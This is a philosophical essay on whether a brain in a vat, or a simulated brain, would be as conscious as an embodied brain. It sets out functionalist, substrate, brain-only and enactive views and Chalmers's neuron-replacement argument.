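# Whether a brain in a vat is as conscious as an embodied brain, and whether the physical make-up of a mind matters

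## An embodied brain, a brain in a vat and a simulated brain

A brain in a vat is a brain that an apparatus keeps alive outside its body. Nobody has built the version that philosophers describe, in which a computer supplies the nerve signals that a body would send. This thought experiment falls between an embodied brain, which sits in a skull and runs a body, and a simulated brain, which is a computer program that models a brain's states and how they change. A vat brain has the same tissue as an embodied brain but, like a simulated brain, has no biological body.

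The comparison raises two separate questions. One is whether a brain becomes less conscious, or stops being conscious, when it loses its body. The other is whether replacing the brain with a program removes anything that matters to consciousness. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone could hold that a mind needs living neurons but not a body, or that it needs a body but a simulated brain with a simulated body would be just as conscious.

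### What "conscious" means

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, that is, if it has any experience at all, such as pain or a dream. It can be conscious without speech, intelligence or self-reflection, and without showing any outward sign. Some patients who are unresponsive after a coma are probably conscious, according to evidence from brain recordings cited in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* by Bayne, Seth and Massimini.

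"As conscious as an embodied brain" can mean two things. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, separate creature consciousness (there is something it is like to be this creature) from state consciousness (there is something it is like to be in this particular state, such as seeing red). Researchers study creature consciousness by comparing people who are awake with people under anaesthesia or in a coma. They study state consciousness by comparing cases where awake people report seeing a face with cases where they miss one. A vat brain might match an embodied brain in creature consciousness but differ in its conscious states, having stranger or poorer experiences.

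### Connected and isolated brains

The phrase "brain in a vat" covers two quite different situations, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

In the classic story, the brain in a vat is connected to a computer. Cosmelli and Thompson (2012), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe surgeons removing your brain, suspending it in nutrients and wiring its nerve endings to a supercomputer, which stimulates them exactly as your body used to. The brain before and the brain after are supposed to have "subjectively indistinguishable mental lives". In the version in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003), the connected brain also acts on a simulated world. The computer simulates a body in that world, which moves when the brain sends out a motor signal, and what the brain receives next depends on that movement.

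In a milder variant, which Pelczar adopts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the brain sits in a vat while radio links join each cut nerve ending to its other half in the brain's own body, which still walks about. The brain remains connected to its real body and the real world, at a distance. The radio restores the nerve signals but not the chemistry that used to reach the brain through the blood, so the vat has to supply that. At the opposite extreme, Thompson and Cosmelli report the philosopher Ned Block's example of a freestanding brain that forms through a chance fluctuation of particles and happens to be in the right state for a given experience. Block holds that it would have that experience, even with no body, computer or past.

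The isolated brain has working life support, but no sensory signals reach it and no motor signals leave it. If it is conscious, it is what Bayne and colleagues call an island of awareness, a conscious system that receives nothing from a body or the world and cannot act on either. The term applies only to conscious systems, so we would have to show that a given isolated brain is conscious before calling it an island of awareness.

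Marcello Massimini, one of the three, explains in CIFAR's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020) why the possibility should be taken seriously. People can be blind, deaf, without feeling or fully paralysed and still be conscious, and nobody would doubt that a patient who could only blink one eye was conscious. Some patients lose even the blink, and Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they remain conscious. This reasoning is reasonable, but it moves from losses that doctors have seen to a total loss that they have not. Nearly all of these patients keep some pathway between brain and body, and all of them still have a living body.

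An isolated brain is easily confused with a connected one. Scientific American's reader question *Do you think a "brain in a vat" ...* (2026) uses the old phrase for the isolated case. One reader replied that the brain would go into shock, because it carries a map of the body and is in constant contact with every part of it. That is a fair worry about an isolated brain, but not about a connected one, which receives all the signals that the map leads it to expect. The reverse mistake is to assume that an isolated brain would have an ordinary day's experience, when only the connected brain has the inputs for that.

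Finding that an isolated brain is conscious would also settle more than finding that it isn't. It would show that consciousness can continue without a body or signals from one, at least for a while and in a brain that once had both. If the isolated brain were not conscious, the connected brain still could be, since the missing signals might explain the difference.

### The older question about knowledge

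Philosophers have mostly used the vat to ask about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the sceptic's reasoning. If you know some fact about the world, then you know that you are not a brain in a vat. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat, so you do not know the fact. This is a modern form of René Descartes's worry about a demon who deceives him in everything. Hilary Putnam replied in 1981 from semantic externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains is a view about what gives sentences their meaning. Roughly, what a word refers to depends on what the speaker has dealt with. A brain that had always been in a vat would use "vat" for something in its computer-made surroundings, and its thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false. Chalmers thinks the lifelong vat brain is mostly right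 about its world, because that world is real and has computation underneath it.

All of them assume the brain has experiences and argue over what it can know or refer to. Whether it has experiences is a separate question. A brain could be wrong about everything outside it and still be fully conscious, as people are in dreams.

### Functionalism, substrate views and physicalism

Functionalism is the view that whether a system is conscious depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. In this example, some kind of neural activity plays that role in humans, but if a silicon state plays it in a Martian,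 the Martian is also in pain.

An early version of functionalism, which Putnam proposed well before he wrote about vats, treats a mind as a table of rules. Each rule has the form "in state S₁, on input I₁, go to state S₂ and give output O₁". The rules don't specify a material. Each rule is also conditional. It describes what would happen if the input came, so it can be true even of an isolated brain, which has no inputs or outputs. Pelczar compares the parts of a brain that deal with the body to a radio's antenna, which could exist without ever receiving a signal. A functionalist can therefore count an isolated brain as conscious, provided that its internal organisation stays intact.

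"What the parts do" is incomplete until someone says which parts. Philosophers need to specify the grain, which is the level of detail at which they describe the system, whether molecule, neuron, group of neurons or program state. On the view that Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, the processing has to match the brain's neuron by neuron. Pelczar's own view requires only that outgoing signals depend on incoming ones in the same way. He illustrates the difference by adapting a thought experiment of Block's, in which a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets replaces the brain. The computer looks up the current pattern of signals from the senses in the first column, sends the body the command in the second, and opens the sheet named in the third. If the sheets are filled in correctly, the body behaves just as it did before, and Pelczar holds that it still has a mind like yours. A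 mainstream functionalist can say that it has no mind, because nothing between input and output resembles what a brain does.

A substrate view is any view on which consciousness depends on physical features that a functional copy could lack. Pelczar takes Block to hold one. In 2022 Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient run mainly on electrical signals that turn into chemical ones and back again, and said it would be foolish to assume that this doesn't matter. This is a reason for caution rather than a proof, since those systems have many other things in common. Pelczar contrasts Block with the philosopher Rosa Cao, who also thinks that consciousness needs biology, but for the functional reason that nothing else can do what living material does. Block could accept that a silicon brain was a perfect functional copy and still deny that it was conscious, whereas Cao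 would deny that it was a perfect copy.

A substrate view could be about causal structure rather than life. Causal structure means which physical parts of a system act directly on which others, and how they would respond if changed. Someone with that view might accept that silicon neurons can support consciousness but deny that a program can. Some functionalists might also have doubts about programs. *Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states* quotes Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of substrate-independence, which says that any of many physical materials can support experience if the system carries out the right computations. This is a particular form of functionalism, and one can believe that function is what counts while doubting that running a program is enough to have the function.

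Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is compatible with both functionalism and the substrate view. A physicalist functionalist holds that any kind of physical state can underlie consciousness if it plays the right role, while a physicalist with a substrate view holds that only some kinds can. So a person can deny that a simulated brain is conscious without believing in a soul, and a physicalist need not accept that the simulation is conscious. Functionalism does not require physicalism either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-physical states could in principle play the same roles, though most functionalists doubt that any do.

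### The cases side by side

The table adds a fifth case, a brain of silicon neurons in an ordinary living body. Each neuron is replaced by one electronic unit with the same connections to its neighbours. "Ordinary computer" means a stored-program computer, which keeps program and data in memory and uses a separate processor to change them.

| | Living tissue | A body to regulate | Sensory input | Action | Functional organisation | Direct causal contact between parts |
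|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied brain | Yes | Yes | From the world | On the world | The original | Yes |
| Connected vat brain | Yes | No, though some say the vat becomes one | From a computer | On a simulated world | Same | Yes |
| Isolated vat brain | Yes | No | None | None | Same at first; may drift | Yes |
| Brain of silicon neurons | No | Yes | From the world | On the world | Same at the grain of neurons | Yes |
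| Brain simulated on an ordinary computer | No | At most a simulated one | Simulated | On a simulated world | Same at the grain of program states | No |

Thompson and Cosmelli defend the enactive view that consciousness is an activity of the whole living body in its surroundings. The vat's life support has to track the brain's needs from moment to moment, and in their view any apparatus good enough to do that would be a substitute body.

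The other is the "No" at the bottom right. In a brain, one neuron releases a chemical and the next neuron responds. In the simulation, both neurons are numbers in memory. The processor reads the first number, works out its effect and writes a new value for the second, so the two stored numbers never act on each other directly. Drawing on this difference, a reader commenting under Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* is inclined to think that artificial neurons could preserve consciousness, at least in principle, but is less sure about a simulation on today's computers, because their causal layout does not match a brain's. At the level of the program, though, the first neuron's state does determine the second's. Whether that is enough depends on whether the program or the hardware is the right level to consider.

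### What a simulation could still lack

Many philosophers and neuroscientists accept that a connected brain in a vat would be conscious. Thomas Metzinger, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, says that such a brain could have exactly the kind of experience that you are having as you read. The following argument assumes that he is right.

1. A connected vat brain is as conscious as an embodied brain.
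2. It has no body, and the world it perceives and acts on is a simulation.
3. So consciousness requires neither a body nor a real world to live in.
4. A simulated brain in a simulated world also lacks those two things, but that can no longer count against it.
5. What, then, does it still lack?

The table contains the answer to the last line: living tissue, and direct causal contact between the parts. The vat brain has both, so its being conscious would not show that either is unnecessary. Replacing a brain with a program is a different kind of change from putting it in a vat, because it changes the brain itself and not just what the brain is attached to. To extend to simulated brains, the argument needs further support, such as the thought experiment in which silicon parts replace the neurons one at a time. Step 4 also doesn't quite follow, since living tissue might not need a body to be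 conscious even if a program does.

The argument still narrows the dispute. Anyone who accepts that the vat brain is conscious but denies that the simulation is can't object only that the simulation has no body or that its world isn't real. They have to point to the tissue, the causal structure or some other physical difference, and explain why experience should depend on it.

Chalmers describes a case that involves both a brain in a vat and a simulated brain. The vat brain's simulated body would naturally have a simulated brain in its skull, if only so that surgeons in that world would find one when they opened it. Suppose the living brain and the simulated one start in matching states and always receive the same inputs. Barring chance events, their states will match for life, and either could be controlling the body. If computation is enough for consciousness, there may be two minds having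 the same experiences at the same moments. If it is not, there is only one mind, the one in the vat. Chalmers leaves open which is the case.

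## Whether the brain is enough or a living body is needed

Most people who expect a connected vat brain to be conscious think experience depends only on what happens inside the brain. On this view, your body matters a great deal to what you see and feel, but only because it affects your brain. If something else affected your brain in exactly the same way, you would notice no difference. Block, who defends this view, calls it orthodox, and many neuroscientists share it. According to its main rival, the enactive view, the brain is only one of the organs involved in experience.

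### What the brain-only view claims

The central claim is that the same neural activity always gives the same experience. Philosophers express this by saying that experience supervenes on the brain, meaning that there can be no difference in experience without some difference in the brain. Block gave a more exact version in his 2005 review of *Action in Perception*, a book by the philosopher Alva Noë. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, he asked for the smallest condition that guarantees an experience, with everything unnecessary to the guarantee removed. Block's answer is that this condition includes nothing outside the brain.

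Applied to the vat, the argument is short.

1. The same neural activity gives the same experience.
2. A connected vat brain has the same neural activity as an embodied brain, because the vat feeds it the same signals and its tissue responds in the same way.
3. So a connected vat brain has the same experiences as an embodied brain.

If this argument works, the vat brain is exactly as conscious as the embodied one. Step 1 is about what experience depends on, and Step 2 is mostly about engineering. Philosophers have tended to grant Step 2 without asking what the equipment would have to do.

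To account for the role of the rest of the brain and body, Block distinguishes the core neural correlate of an experience from the total neural correlate. The core correlate is the activity that makes it, for example, an experience of red rather than green, and the total correlate adds the activity that lets someone be conscious at all. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that even the total correlate is enough only under certain background conditions, which normally include a body and its surroundings. On the brain-only view, everything outside the brain is a background condition, so a vat containing the whole brain holds both correlates, and the apparatus only has to supply the background conditions.

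### Evidence from stimulation, dreams and phantom limbs

A surgeon who stimulates part of the brain can sometimes make a patient hear music or smell flowers that aren't there. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, mentions such cases along with dreams, in which people have vivid experiences while their bodies do very little.

Even some critics of the brain-only view accept much of this. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan thinks that the quality of a sensation consists in the laws by which our movements change what we sense. On his account, red looks red because of how the light reaching the eye changes as we move our eyes or tilt a red surface. In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), O'Regan nonetheless grants that stimulating the brain can activate it much as ordinary seeing does, and that the person then has the experience of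 ordinary seeing until they blink or move their eyes and the scene fails to change as a real one would. They still have a visual experience after that, but of an object that behaves oddly. Block adds that people can still form visual images after losing their eyes or their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, quoted by Clark and by Thompson and Cosmelli, notes that every part of the body we can feel is represented in the brain. Damage to the relevant brain area takes the feeling away, but people who have lost a limb may still feel pain in it. He adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain that change in step with both the content and the timing of a person's experience.

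Dreams and brain stimulation are strong evidence that the content of an experience depends on the brain rather than the sense organ or the limb. They are weaker evidence that a brain could have experiences without a body, because the dreamer and the patient on the operating table both have a heart, lungs, glands and a nervous system regulating them. Thompson and Cosmelli object to Prinz that the subjects in all the experiments matching brain activity to experience are already conscious. The experiments can show what makes the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house, but not what makes the person conscious. Clark, who favours the brain-only view, also thinks that dreams and stimulation don't settle the matter. Some experiences might need nothing beyond the brain while others need more.

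### Causing an experience and being part of it

Block gave his clearest statement of the brain-only view in response to a book by Noë, who holds nearly the opposite view. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) compares perception, including sight, to the way a blind person taps around a cluttered room, finding out what is there over time through skilled movement. In an example that Clark quotes, Noë suggests that rolling a liquid over the tongue is perhaps the only biologically possible way to get exactly the flavour of a sip of wine. If so, the liquid, the tongue and the rolling would all be part of the experience's physical basis.

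Block replies that Noë has confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Something can help bring about an experience without being part of what the experience consists in. Clark gives the example of a television, where the incoming signal controls the picture from moment to moment, but the transmitter is not part of what makes up the picture. Similarly, rolling the wine might put the brain into a state it could hardly reach otherwise, but the taste might consist only in that state.

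One of Noë's best pieces of evidence comes from devices that turn camera images into touch. A blind person wears a camera connected to a grid of small stimulators on the back or the tongue. After some practice, many users report that the feeling of touch gives way to something more like vision, and they duck when a ball comes towards them. This happens only after they have moved the camera themselves and learned how the touches change as it moves. Noë takes this to show that what an experience is like depends on how brain activity fits into a loop of moving and sensing. Clark answers that the loop may only have been needed to train the brain, whose activity could then be enough for the experience. He seems right that this is possible, since the studies show that movement matters to learning but not whether the experience still depends on the loop afterwards.

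Block also argues that bodily skill and conscious sight can vary independently. In an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, people reached for blocks placed between 5 and 70 degrees away from where they were looking. Their grip was about equally accurate throughout, although conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees than at 5. If seeing consisted in skilled dealings with objects, Block thinks, someone would have to say which skills count, and he doubts that anyone could do so without first checking which ones accompany conscious experience. O'Regan replies that they all count. For him, being able to grasp what you can hardly make out is part of what it is like to see something at the edge of vision. So the experiment doesn't refute him, but his reply makes his account harder to test, because he could treat almost any result as another law of seeing.

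### Clark's argument from timing

Clark admits that the body's possibly being merely a cause of experience doesn't show that it is one, and he expects a stalemate. Suppose the brain goes through a certain sequence of states only when the body and world drive it in a certain way. One side will say that the body and world are part of the machinery of experience, and the other will say that they only provide input to it. Clark compares the situation to an orchestra that can't play in quite that way without its conductor.

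Clark tries to break the stalemate with a point about speed. According to a popular group of theories, conscious experience requires separate groups of neurons to fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other, perhaps because this is how the brain binds a colour, a shape and a movement into one scene. Clark takes from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith the idea that the body, with its mass and slow muscles, acts as a low-pass filter. It blocks fast signals and lets slow ones through, as a wall blocks the treble of music next door but not the bass. The fast coordination can therefore happen only inside the nervous system, so the body can send signals in but can't take part in the process that produces the experience.

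This gives Clark a reason other than habit for drawing the line at the edge of the nervous system. The reason holds only if the theories about synchronised firing, or others with the same demands on timing, are right. Clark acknowledges this and includes the word "probably" in his full title. He also limits the result to human beings as they were in 2009, since a fast enough link between brain and machine might one day extend the physical basis of experience beyond the brain. Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, describes Clark's position as cautious and based on the lack of decisive arguments for the other side.

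Thompson and Cosmelli make three replies to Clark's timing argument. The first is that the body isn't much of a filter, because light passes through the lens and into the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time the brain takes to build up a coordinated response. But this covers only incoming signals, and Clark was mainly concerned with loops that go out through the muscles and back, which are slow. The second is that Clark treats perception as an internal state, while enactive theorists take it to be an interaction with the world. This is true, but it restates the disagreement. The third and better reply is that what you see may change many times a second, but being awake and conscious at all is a much steadier condition. There is no obvious reason why its basis must be fast, so it could include slow things such as hormones. The timing argument therefore has most force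 for particular experiences and rather little for consciousness as such, which is the main question about a brain in a vat.

### What a working vat would have to do

Cosmelli and Thompson begin their enactive argument by asking what a vat would have to do to keep a human brain working normally outside its body. They find that each requirement leads to a more demanding one.

The brain would have to float in something like its own cerebrospinal fluid, which the apparatus would have to keep renewing because the fluid carries away waste. The brain would also need a constant blood supply, since even a brief drop, as when someone stands up too quickly, can cause faintness. Blood flow would have to adjust to local demand as well. When neurons in one area become more active, they and their supporting cells release substances that make the vessels there deliver more blood. The vat could keep the brain's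 own vessels or replace them with artificial ones, but artificial ones would have to detect and respond to local changes about as well as the originals.

Something must also pump the blood and keep the right amounts of oxygen, sugar, salts and proteins in it. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from consuming oxygen. In an ordinary body, the brain helps control its own supply. Active connections between neurons cause nearby supporting cells to take up more sugar from the blood. The brain can also raise blood sugar by prompting the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenalin, while the pancreas releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less sugar. A vat without adrenal glands, a pancreas, muscle or fat would need some other way to regulate the brain's supply.

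The brain's needs at any moment depend on what it is doing, and most of its activity starts from within. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle that the brain uses no more than 1 per cent of its energy to deal with demands from the outside world. So nobody could schedule the life support in advance, or run it by deciding from outside what the brain ought to need. The life support has to respond to the brain's activity as it happens, and since that activity also changes in response to the life support, each regulates the other. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that the life support will most likely have to maintain itself too, as an organism does.

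A brain kept alive in a vat, and perhaps conscious, would also need sensory signals from the vat to have ordinary experiences of a world. For sight alone, the vat would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the right pattern and change that pattern at once whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes. Dennett had considered the engineering earlier and thought that no computer could calculate all this quickly enough, and that there were far too many possibilities to store the answers beforehand. Each burst of stimulation would also upset the brain's chemistry, and the life support would have to correct it immediately.

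Real bodies do some of this work themselves. According to a modelling study that Cosmelli and Thompson describe, the feeding muscles of the sea slug *Aplysia* respond slowly, and their response depends on their recent activity. Feeding well depends on the muscles and nervous system working together, rather than on signals from the nervous system alone. Cosmelli and Thompson think the only practical way to reproduce this interaction is to give the brain physical sense organs and limbs, artificial if necessary, and let it control them.

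By this stage the vat regulates its own supply of matter and energy together with the brain, and has senses and limbs that the brain directs. They propose as a null hypothesis, a default to hold until it is shown to be wrong, that any vat good enough for the job would be a substitute body, and that the brain in it would be part of an embodied creature in a world.

Cosmelli and Thompson also describe how bodies and brains develop together. For instance, twitches during sleep help to fit an animal's spinal reflexes to its anatomy, and hormones influence which connections form. But a brain removed from an adult has already gone through this development, and they don't dispute the common view that a brain's past is irrelevant to whether it is conscious now. Their argument rests on what a working brain needs from moment to moment.

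### Bodily regulation and feeling

The argument so far is about keeping a brain running, and someone could accept it while thinking that consciousness is a separate matter. The work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is meant to connect the two. Damasio thinks that a basic feeling of being oneself arises as the nervous system monitors the body and keeps it alive. Structures from the brainstem up to the cortex continually map the state of the heart, gut, muscles and balance organs, and send out adjustments that keep the body within safe limits. This map gives the mind a stable point of reference while sights and sounds change. Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, gives the leading role to a midbrain region where signals about emotion, movement and the senses meet. Both think that the changing contents of experience rest on a constant background of awareness, which includes some feeling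 of self and is part of the regulation of life. Damage to parts of the midbrain can cause a coma or vegetative state, which fits this idea.

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio suspected that a brain in a vat "might indeed have some mind" if someone fed its cut nerves realistic signals. But he argued that the experimenter would then have built a substitute for the body, which would confirm that a normal mind needs inputs like those from a body. He also doubted that the inputs would ever match those a real body sends back when the brain reacts emotionally to something.

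The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who is otherwise sympathetic, thought Damasio's argument was confused. If the vat can reproduce the brain's inputs exactly, Shapiro saw no reason why the brain would have only some mind and not a normal one. If it can't, he thought Damasio had refused to consider the thought experiment. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by saying that identical inputs do not guarantee identical brain states. They argue that the brain is so sensitive to small differences, and so much of its input results from its own earlier activity, that two brains that started out alike would soon differ. Because the system also contains random noise, they think an exact match is probably impossible.

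This is a problem for step 2 of the brain-only argument taken literally, but less of a problem for the idea behind it. If an embodied brain had been subject to slightly different noise this morning, it would also be in different states by now, and it would be no less conscious. A vat brain can likewise be as conscious as an embodied brain without matching a particular one state by state, as long as it keeps working the way embodied brains do. Thompson and Cosmelli come close to accepting this when they say it is an open question whether a less exact match would be enough for some kind of consciousness.

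Another difficulty in using Damasio's work against the brain-only view is that the structures he and Panksepp describe are in the brain, and so are the midbrain injuries. If a feeling of self depends on a map of the body, a brain-only theorist can say that it depends on the map itself, and that the body's role is to keep the map up to date. The work gives good reason to think that regulating a body is closely tied to being conscious, and a vat that neglected this would probably produce a very disturbed mind or none at all. But the work fits a causal role for the body about as well as a constitutive one.

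### What follows if the vat is a substitute body

Cosmelli and Thompson infer from their engineering claims that the body, or something that does its work, is part of the physical basis of consciousness. They argue that if some brain processes can't occur without a body, and those include the ones crucial for consciousness, then we have reason to think that the body does more than causally support consciousness.

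Even if experience continuously depends on the body, that alone doesn't show that the body is part of what experience consists in. A patient may be awake on a ventilator and would lose consciousness within minutes if it stopped, yet hardly anyone would call the ventilator part of what the patient's experience consists in. An enactivist can answer that the ventilator replaces only one function while the rest of the body carries on, and that it doesn't respond to the brain as finely as the vat must. Both points are fair. But if supplying oxygen only helps cause experience, the enactivist still has to explain why supplying oxygen, sugar and hormones more responsively would be part of what experience consists in.

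The substitute for the body also doesn't have to be alive in any ordinary sense. Cosmelli and Thompson call for a "living body" or a "whole living system", but they allow the vat to be artificial as long as its organisation is similar enough to a body's. Their claim that the vat must maintain itself is also the least secure part of their engineering argument. The brain needs support that responds quickly and locally, and a machine that ran on mains electricity and relied on technicians for repairs could perhaps provide it without maintaining itself. Whether such a machine could be good enough is a question for engineers, and it might not be. As it stands, the argument supports the claim that a conscious brain must interact with a system that does certain things. A functionalist could accept that claim, which is much weaker than Anil Seth's suspicion that being alive itself matters.

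The conclusion also changes what the thought experiment compares. Comparing a brain in a vat with an embodied brain is meant to show what difference the body makes. But if every adequate vat is a body, the connected vat brain is embodied too, and a match between the two doesn't show whether a brain could do without a body. That is a reasonable criticism of using the vat to prove the brain-only view. It doesn't prove the enactive view either, because there is no longer a case without a body to examine. We can still ask whether a brain supported by pumps, sensors and a computer would be as conscious as one in a human body. Thompson and Cosmelli give no reason to think it wouldn't be, provided that the equipment is good enough.

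Clark, who is on the other side of the debate, reaches a similar verdict on the vat. He imagines a brain that has lost the ability to see motion because one area is damaged, and a vat that restores the ability by supplying whatever that area used to supply. Nobody would conclude that the area plays no part in seeing motion in ordinary people. By the same reasoning, a vat that makes up for the lack of a body can't show that the body plays no part in ordinary experience. If it could, we might keep removing pieces of the brain until a single neuron was left in an enormously complicated vat, and conclude that experience depends only on that neuron. Clark therefore bases his case on timing instead. His point limits what we can infer from the vat about the basis of experience, but it gives no reason to doubt that a brain in a good vat would have experiences.

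### Whether brain and body can be explained separately

To the charge that they have shown only that consciousness depends causally on the body, Thompson and Cosmelli reply that their main question is what a science of consciousness should try to explain, not what experience metaphysically consists in. They think such a science can't explain the brain's contribution apart from the body's.

Cosmelli and Thompson take the test from the philosopher Susan Hurley. To find out whether an inner factor explains something on its own, you imagine moving it to different surroundings while keeping it the same. The brain in a vat is supposed to be such a case. But if a brain keeps working normally only in surroundings that do what a body does, putting it in a vat doesn't separate it from anything relevant. Cosmelli and Thompson add that you couldn't switch consciousness on and off by changing neurons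 alone, because each change in neural activity alters blood flow, chemistry and hormones, which in turn alter neural activity. Given so much feedback, they doubt that there is a definite answer to which part is the basis of consciousness and which part supports it.

Thompson and Cosmelli accept that experience may still supervene on the brain, so that any two creatures in the same brain state would have the same experience. This could be true even if no brain could get into that state without a body. Hurley and Noë went further and denied that experience supervenes on the brain, partly on the evidence of people who wear goggles that tint the scene differently as their eyes move. After the wearers adapt, a white object looks white again, although the brain activity behind the experience has changed. Thompson and Cosmelli aren't persuaded, since the two patterns of activity might have something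 more abstract in common.

This is a large concession. If the same brain state always brings the same experience, then step 1 of the brain-only argument may be true, and the dispute is over how best to explain experience. Their case is stronger on that narrower question, but I would not call it conclusive, because a car's engine and cooling system also affect each other constantly, and mechanics can still work out which one turns the wheels.

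Cosmelli and Thompson would answer that brain and body are far more entangled than that. They may be right, but the extent of the entanglement has to be measured, and Clark's point about timing is one attempt to do so.

Thompson and Cosmelli also ask whether "the brain" in the vat includes only neurons and their connections, or also the glial cells that support them and the immune cells that affect mood and pain. A brain-only theorist can accommodate most of this, because glial cells are in the skull too, and a hormone from elsewhere acts on the brain once it gets there. But the question does show that "the same neural activity" is less definite than it sounds. Noë and Thompson (2004) remark that we wouldn't recognise a minimal neural basis for experience even if we saw one, since nobody knows how neural processes give rise to experience. That ignorance is a reason to doubt confident claims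 on either side, whether that the brain is enough or that the rest of the body is needed.

Thompson and Cosmelli disagree most sharply with Block about his freestanding brain, which forms by chance and, he thinks, has experiences. They doubt that it could hold together long enough, and see no scientific reason to expect any experience if it did. They compare it to a stomach outside a body that goes through the same states as a stomach inside one. In their view, the brain isn't experiencing anything, just as the stomach isn't digesting anything.

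The comparison assumes what it needs to show. Digesting is something a stomach does to food, so it can't happen without food. But the detached stomach would still contract and release acid if it went through the same states. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like digesting or more like contracting. Noë has a different objection, that a duplicate existing for an instant would have no experience because experience takes time. Clark answers by letting the accident last longer, so that the duplicate brain goes through the whole sequence of states.

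### The connected and the isolated vat brain

Both sides expect nearly the same of the connected vat brain but describe it differently. A brain-only theorist expects it to be exactly as conscious as an embodied brain if its neural activity is the same, and thinks it has no body. An enactivist can also expect it to be conscious, if the equipment regulates its chemistry and responds to its actions well enough, but thinks the equipment has become its body. They disagree about a simpler vat that sends convincing signals down the nerves but provides only crude life support. Even a brain-only theorist, though, would expect this brain's consciousness to be affected if the poor chemistry disturbed its activity.

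The two views differ more clearly over the isolated vat brain. On the brain-only view, losing input and output does not in itself reduce consciousness, as long as the brain keeps up the right kind of activity. Cosmelli and Thompson use Raichle's estimate for their own purposes, but it gives some support to the brain-only view. If so little of the brain's energy goes on dealing with the world, it is easier to believe that much of its activity would continue if it were cut off from the world. Energy use is only a rough guide, though, and the activity that continued might not be the kind that supports consciousness.

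The enactive answer depends on whether a substitute body must provide both life regulation and interaction with a world, or only life regulation. The full hypothesis requires both, so an isolated brain, which can't control senses or limbs, shouldn't be conscious. But before they bring in senses and limbs, Cosmelli and Thompson say that a brain and life support that properly regulated each other would give us reason to believe in "some kind of phenomenal subjectivity". An isolated brain with very good life support might have that much. With a simple pump and a fixed supply of nutrients, it wouldn't on either version. Cases of patients whose brains or hemispheres have lost contact with the outside world are relevant to whether interaction is essential, but they can't show whether life regulation is, because a living body still keeps the disconnected tissue alive.

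## The argument that a simulation lacks nothing a brain in a vat has

Both sides of the debate over the body's role in consciousness can accept that a connected vat brain would be conscious. A simulated brain differs from a vat brain in material and in how its parts work together. People who argue that these differences don't matter usually introduce them in stages.

1. A connected vat brain is conscious.
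2. If surgeons replace one of its neurons with an artificial part that does the same job, its experience stays the same.
3. So a brain in which silicon parts have replaced all the neurons has the same experience as the original.
4. A program with the same organisation as the silicon brain has the same experience as the silicon brain.
5. So a simulated brain with the same inputs is as conscious as a connected vat brain.

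The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4. The move from step 2 to step 3 also needs care, because billions of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large one. The best-known defence of the replacement steps avoids this problem because it is based on what the half-replaced brains would be like.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

That defence comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the parts, without mentioning what the parts are made of. His principle of organisational invariance is that two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind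 of experience. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks describing a brain at the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

Chalmers argues by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of you, called Robot, has your organisation but no experience. A series of cases connects you to Robot. In the first, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that takes in electrical and chemical signals, computes what signals the neuron would have sent in response, and sends them. Next they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate digitally, without any chemistry between them. The silicon region grows until no neurons are left. If glial cells turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. You behave the same way throughout because your organisation never changes.

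Since you are conscious and Robot is not, consciousness must either stop suddenly somewhere along the series or fade gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden stop hard to believe. It would mean that replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, switches off a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

If consciousness fades instead, someone in the middle has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he experiences only pale pink, a distant rumble and a slight twinge. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences. He concludes that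 consciousness would not fade, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

Some people are badly wrong about their experience, such as patients with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that illness has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do. The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which you realise that you are going blind and try to say so, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. You would have true beliefs that you couldn't express. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the brain for these beliefs to be, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the chips, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips have the beliefs.

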